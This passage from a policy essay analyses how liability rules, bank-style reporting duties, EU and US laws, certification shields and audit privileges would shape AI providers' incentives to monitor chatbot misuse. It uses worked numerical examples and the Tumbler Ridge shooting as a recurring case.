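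Weil replies that developers will still have strong reasons to invest if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, and that governments can subsidize whatever benefits the market does not reward. Ramakrishnan points out that a provider would take a general subsidy and still refuse the request for security code. That is a good answer, but it leaves out monitoring. If a provider could recognize most of the dangerous users from the rest of their conversations, it could refuse them and answer everyone else. Strict liability would make this ability very valuable, so it might lead to more monitoring as well as more refusals.

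A compromise would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, like storing explosives in a city. But they have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users, so a legislature would probably have to act. Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone can draw the line clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software is harder to classify. Even with a clear line, the rule would not cover ordinary fraud, stalking or most shootings.

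The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on strict liability would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. A provider could still offer a business customer zero data retention, but could not make the customer pay the provider's damages if someone used the model to hurt people.

### Open weights and privacy

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor the people who use them, so these rules instead affect its decision to publish. Ramakrishnan describes how strict liability perversely rewards a developer for releasing a model in this form, which is harder to control. When a criminal uses a downloaded model to help him attack a company, the victim will often be unable to show which model he used, whereas the logs of the developer's own service could have shown it. The victim faces the same difficulty under negligence, but a jury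 can also find that publishing the weights was careless. Services that keep no logs also benefit from this difficulty of proof.

Product liability may not cover open-weight models. In the United States it generally applies to commercial distribution, so a developer that publishes a model for purely scientific reasons is probably exempt, while one with a business motive might not be. The European directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but it covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of its business. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a company that removes a model's safeguards and sells access to the result. A criminal who removes the safeguards for his own use has not put a product on the market, so his victims would have to argue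 that the original model was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

Open release can also be worth the risk. Ramakrishnan notes that a model good at finding software flaws may help defenders more than attackers. A court can consider this benefit under negligence, but it doesn't change what the developer owes under strict liability.

Strict liability can also lead to excessive surveillance. A provider pays for the harm done by every attacker it misses, but usually not for the lost privacy of the thousands of harmless people whose conversations its reviewers read. It therefore has reason to lower the cutoff at which its classifier flags conversations, keep all its data and ban anyone who seems alarming. Under negligence, a provider can argue to the jury that it had good reasons to choose a less intrusive system. Jurors who have just heard about a murder may give this argument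 little weight, so negligence could lead to excessive surveillance too. Data protection law limits the problem in Europe, because the directive leaves those rules in force.

### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so no liability rule gives it a full incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability handles this problem worse than negligence does. In his example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety programs. The last column adds the cost of the program to the developer's expected payment, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion.

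| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced program if courts accept that program as reasonable care, because a developer that adopts it owes no damages and pays only $50 million.

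But negligence helps only while the required care costs less than the developer stands to lose. In this example, the comprehensive program is socially worthwhile, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and reduces the expected harm by $800 million. If courts required it, however, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and would do better to choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy.

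Most misuse is far less costly than this, and a large provider could pay for the harm from a shooting or a fraud. A startup with a few million dollars might not be able to, and such startups also have the weakest commercial reasons to monitor.

### Records that help plaintiffs

Under all these rules, a provider can still lose a case because of something it wrote down. Suppose a provider audits its reviewers and finds that they dismiss a third of the serious threats they see. If it does not hire more people, the audit will be the best evidence in the next victim's negligence case. The audit could also support punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when a defendant knowingly ignored a serious risk. A provider that monitors but never audits its monitoring avoids creating this evidence. Negligence can therefore make providers look for dangerous users while discouraging them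 from checking how well their monitoring works.

Ramakrishnan explains that strict liability does not solve this problem, because evidence of fault can still lead to punitive damages and make juries more generous. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, since the victim needs to prove little else to win.

One way to reduce the problem is to let victims win without the company's internal records. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer that the developer was negligent when a model behaves in a plainly unacceptable way, such as by encouraging a user to kill himself. A chatbot that helped a man after he said he was going to shoot someone would seem to qualify. The victim would still need the conversation, but not the reviewers' notes or the audit, so the provider would gain less by not having those records.

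He also suggests that legislatures make a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. This would help, but only against developers that lose, and a developer with no records is less likely to lose. If keeping no records halves the chance of losing, the damages would have to double to cancel that advantage. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully correct these incentives. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate the risks before anyone is hurt, with outsiders checking that they do.

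## Duties to monitor, and protection for companies that do

American banks must monitor their customers for crime, and the law protects them when they report what they find. A similar duty on AI providers would penalize them for not monitoring, regardless of what they knew about a particular user. But providers would also send more private conversations to the police, including some from harmless people.

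### How banks look for money laundering

The Bank Secrecy Act, in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance § 5318*, requires every bank to have a program against money laundering, with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Banks must also identify their customers and anyone who owns or controls a company that opens an account. In November 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed writing into its rules that banks need not repeat the ownership check for each new account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). An AI provider may know little more about a user than an email address and payment card. Identity checks would make it harder for banned users to come back, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, but would also end anonymous use for everyone else.

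Under eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks*, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It must also phone the authorities immediately about ongoing laundering. "Has reason to suspect" is a form of constructive knowledge, so a bank can't avoid the duty to report by leaving its alerts unread.

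A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report, and it must refuse to hand the report over if a private litigant subpoenas it. The customer cannot sue the bank for filing the report or for not disclosing it. The government can still take action against the bank, however, and the secrecy does not cover the underlying account records. A fraud victim can use those records to argue that the bank knowingly helped the fraudster, but cannot see the reports.

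If a similar rule had covered OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge families could still have demanded the chat logs, but not any report OpenAI had made to the police. OpenAI never made a report, so a rule that protected only reports would not have covered the reviewers' alleged recommendation. This incentive seems sensible, because a provider would get the most protection by reporting and the least by dismissing its reviewers' concerns.

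Banks can also share information about suspected launderers with one another under a safe harbor. More than 7,200 institutions had registered to do so in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). AI providers could use a similar arrangement when a banned user moves to a competitor.

Congress could impose these duties on banks more easily than it could order AI providers to read conversations. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for their bank's records, but courts may well treat chatbot conversations more like private letters.

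### When fines produce too many reports

Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Investigators use them. FinCEN states that 11.7% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened that year began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, usually a suspicious activity report. This doesn't show how many of the 4.8 million were worth filing. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports are useful, so FinCEN can't give banks feedback on them.

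Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how heavy fines can make such reports less informative. In his model, a bank pays a fine if the authorities prosecute money laundering that it did not report, but pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. It therefore reports even a transaction that looks ordinary if

chance of laundering × chance that the authorities uncover it × fine > cost of a report

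Suppose 100 out of 10,000 transfers are money laundering. The bank's checks flag 90 of them, along with 990 innocent transfers. If the bank reports only these 1,080 transfers, about one report in 12 is correct. The other 8,920 transfers look ordinary, but ten of them are also laundering. Suppose each report costs the bank $50 and the authorities uncover 5% of unreported laundering. If the fine for failing to report a laundering transfer is above about $892,000, the bank does best to report all 10,000 transfers, and only one report in 100 is correct. The police then learn nothing from the reports, because the bank has not told them which transfers look suspicious.

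The fine can also be too small. If checking each transfer costs $10, a fine below about $34,000 gives the bank no reason to check. Between the two figures, the bank checks its transfers and reports only the suspicious ones.

Takáts's 2006 draft found some support for the model in American data. Fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and declined afterward. This is fairly weak evidence, because prosecutors may have changed their priorities for other reasons, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

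Evidence from Italy suggests that official pressure need not make banks' reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspection may work better than a fine for each missed case, because an inspector can look at the whole monitoring system and criticize useless reports as well as missing ones.

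Takáts suggested lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period without fines for banks that report well. American regulators are now considering more lenient enforcement. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed making banks' anti-money-laundering programs less of a "check-the-box" exercise. Once a bank had properly established its program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). In July, the Federal Reserve proposed a similar focus on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

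This is close to the duty that Arlen and Kraakman recommended, under which a firm that monitors properly is not liable for the wrongs it misses. It would give banks less reason to file a report on every doubtful customer. But if regulators mainly check whether a bank has a written program, a bank could satisfy them with a well-written manual even if it had too few staff to follow it.

### Voluntary monitoring in Europe

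By contrast, Article 8 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) bars any general obligation on online services to monitor what their users post. Article 7 protects services that choose to monitor.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a service that hosts users' content is not liable for illegal material unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. Under Article 7, quoted in *EU Digital Law. Art 7 DSA Voluntary own-initiative investigations and legal compliance* (2025), a host does not lose this protection "solely because" it investigates voluntarily, "in good faith and in a diligent manner". A European court therefore can't hold a service responsible for every post merely because it moderated some of them, as the New York court did with Prodigy.

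But what a host finds through its own investigations still counts as knowledge. In the invented example, Article 7 would not remove the provider's $10 million liability for the ten users it detected but failed to stop, whereas Section 230's broader immunity would.

AI providers may not get even this much protection for what their models write. In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng points out that the hosting exemption covers information that a user provides and asks the service to store, which does not describe a chatbot's answer. Feng proposes a rule for Germany under which a chatbot provider would normally have a duty to act once a rights holder or trusted third party notified it of a specific infringement. Applications with a higher risk of infringement might also need proactive monitoring.

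For most applications, Feng's rule would not penalize a provider's own monitoring, because the knowledge would come from other people's notices. The rule would suit copyright and defamation, where the victim can see the harm and complain, but it would be much less useful against violence, because the victim of a planned attack usually doesn't know about it.

### Russmedia and the duty to check before publishing

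In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that Russmedia, which ran an online marketplace in Romania, had a duty to check advertisements, even though it had complied with the hosting rules. In 2018 an unidentified person had posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, and an appeal court reversed the award because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host.

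The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that Russmedia was responsible under data protection law for the personal data in its advertisements. Before publishing an advertisement, it must identify any sensitive data, such as a claim about someone's sex life, and then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If not, it must normally refuse the advertisement. The hosting exemption does not excuse it from these duties.

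Ignorance is therefore no defense for a website in Russmedia's position. Heise's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* illustrates how differently the two sets of rules treat similar posts. If a user posts an insult, the site has to remove it only after learning of it, but if the insult also gives the victim's name and political views, the site has to catch it before publication.

The court asserted that requiring a site to find advertisements that contain sensitive data is not general monitoring. Woods (2025) notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the court did not explain why, although a site may have to scan everything to find them. She also asks whether such checks could make a site less neutral and so disqualify it from the hosting exemption in other cases. If they did, European law would penalize a site for checks that the law itself requires.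 Prodigy was in a better position, since it could at least stop moderating.

The ruling concerns what a site publishes, so it probably has little direct effect on private chatbot conversations. It could matter more to an AI service that displays users' generated images in a public gallery. The court also relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use, which let the company copy, modify and distribute users' advertisements for its own purposes.

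### Laws that require incident reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. A single death can count if an AI system led to it, even indirectly. Tracking requires somewhat more than forwarding the reports a developer receives, and the act's voluntary code suggests checking sources such as police and media reports. A developer could do that without reading users' conversations. It would learn of a shooting, for example, after the police did, but it would have to work out whether its model contributed.

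American states have mostly focused on much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They also include some cases in which a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight victims died, would fall well below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

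New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028.

None of these three laws expressly requires a company to search its users' conversations for misuse. Their reporting duties begin when the company learns of an incident, so they resemble the federal duty to report child abuse images. These duties are unlikely to discourage monitoring much, since reporting takes little effort and incidents on this scale are hard to miss. But they give a company little reason to look for the frauds, threats and stalking that make up most misuse.

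California indirectly pushes companies to monitor. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. This makes any promise to monitor for such incidents enforceable. But the developer writes the framework itself, and vague promises are easier to keep.

Audits like those in Illinois could also catch problems before anyone is hurt. Suppose a provider promises that people will review its most serious flags within a day, and then cuts its review team in half. An auditor can notice the resulting delay without knowing anything about a particular user. But an auditor who checks only whether the provider has kept its promises cannot object to a provider that promised very little, so the auditor also needs to judge whether the promises are adequate.

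### Canada and the risk of wrongful referrals

Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), two researchers at McGill University, urged the Canadian government not to respond simply by making AI companies report users to the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* recommended bringing chatbots under a new version of an online safety bill. Companies would have to assess the risks of violence and self-harm, publish plans to reduce them, and disclose how they flag content and when they contact the police. An independent regulator could penalize those that didn't comply.

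This approach would make ignorance less useful, because a provider with no monitoring would have to defend that choice to the regulator even if it had never learned of a dangerous user. But a provider could produce an impressive risk assessment and change nothing. A regulator could make this less likely by asking for figures, such as how many serious flags staff opened last month and how long they took.

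Owen and Hayes object that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also take seriously OpenAI's concern that young people could suffer if police arrived unannounced at their homes. But they argue that OpenAI should not decide alone how to balance these risks.

Takáts's model suggests that a reporting duty could go badly wrong. In the earlier calculation, a provider's classifier flagged 90 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, and reviewers cut these to 81 and about 100. Suppose a law fined the provider heavily for every attacker it failed to report, but protected it from lawsuits over mistaken reports. The provider might then send the police every flag without review. The police would receive reports on nine more dangerous people and about 9,900 more harmless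 ones than if reviewers had screened the flags, and would probably have to ignore most of the reports.

A mistaken report about a chatbot user could also do more harm than one about a bank transfer. Takáts mentions that Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, was once falsely reported for money laundering. Dole had the means to defend himself, but a teenager who has told a chatbot about violent thoughts may not. The teenager may be frightened, mentally ill or writing a story, and the report would contain their own words.

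A duty to run a competent review system is better than a duty to report every possible threat. Providers should have legal protection for referrals they make carefully and in good faith, because fear of lawsuits could otherwise keep them from reporting real threats. But the protection should not cover a provider that forwards flags without reading them. The Bank Secrecy Act's immunity is a poor model because its text does not expressly require good faith or care.

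### Liability shields for certified companies

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have an incentive to accept this oversight because it would protect them from tort claims over their users' misuse. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards this system might encourage.

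In the invented example, this kind of protection would remove the $10 million penalty for monitoring. Monitoring would then cost only $5 million plus the certification fee, so a provider that gains $8 million in business from it would probably monitor.

The shield would do little for a provider that has no commercial reason to monitor, because that provider already pays nothing under an actual-knowledge rule. Justice Sotomayor made the same point about the copyright safe harbor in Cox. Ball's bargain would attract more companies if courts first held AI providers to ordinary negligence, under which not monitoring costs the hypothetical provider $50 million.

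A complete shield also prevents the victims of the ten users the provider mishandled from suing, which removes part of the provider's reason to be careful. That leaves the certifiers to make sure providers are careful. Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost and technical standards, and includes safeguards against their lowering standards to win business. But developers would choose their own certifiers, and would naturally prefer one that checks whether a classifier exists over one that tests how often their reviewers miss real threats.

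A presumption of due care is a weaker form of protection. The court assumes a company that followed an approved standard was careful, but the victim can try to prove otherwise. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, offered such a presumption to developers accused of allowing algorithmic discrimination. Since 2018, Ohio has gone somewhat further by giving companies a defense to some data breach lawsuits if their security programs follow a recognized standard.

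For misuse monitoring, a presumption seems better than a complete shield. A provider with a sound system would not have to defend its classifier's cutoff in every lawsuit, but a victim could still win by showing that a reviewer had read her attacker's plan and closed the file without telling anyone. Providers would also gain less from adopting procedures only on paper, because they could lose their protection by ignoring them. However, a presumption would reassure providers less than a shield would, because they might still have to hand over their records and go to trial.

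### Privilege for internal reviews

Neither form of protection fully prevents a provider's audit of its own reviewers from becoming evidence against it. A legislature could instead make such audits privileged, so that the provider could study its mistakes without creating evidence for future plaintiffs.

American hospitals have a privilege of this kind. Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a registered patient safety organization, and the patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain that analysis. They can still obtain the patient's medical records and other ordinary evidence of what happened.

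The law could protect an AI provider's audits of its monitoring in the same way, while still giving victims access to the conversations, flags and account decisions. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the privilege would cover a later study of why OpenAI didn't contact the police, but not the reviewers' alleged recommendation, because that was part of the original decision. If the privilege covered such recommendations too, the families would lose some of their best evidence, and providers would have less reason to listen to their own staff.

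Companies would try to stretch the privilege. Meta's lawyers allegedly involved themselves in sensitive research so that the company could keep it confidential, and an AI provider could similarly label its routine reviews as audits. A narrow definition would help, as would excluding documents the provider uses to decide what to do about a particular user.

A privilege also doesn't make a company fix what it finds. The provider could learn from an audit that its reviewers miss a third of serious threats and change nothing, with less risk than before that anyone would find out. Regulators should therefore be able to read the privileged audits and check what the provider did in response, even if plaintiffs cannot.
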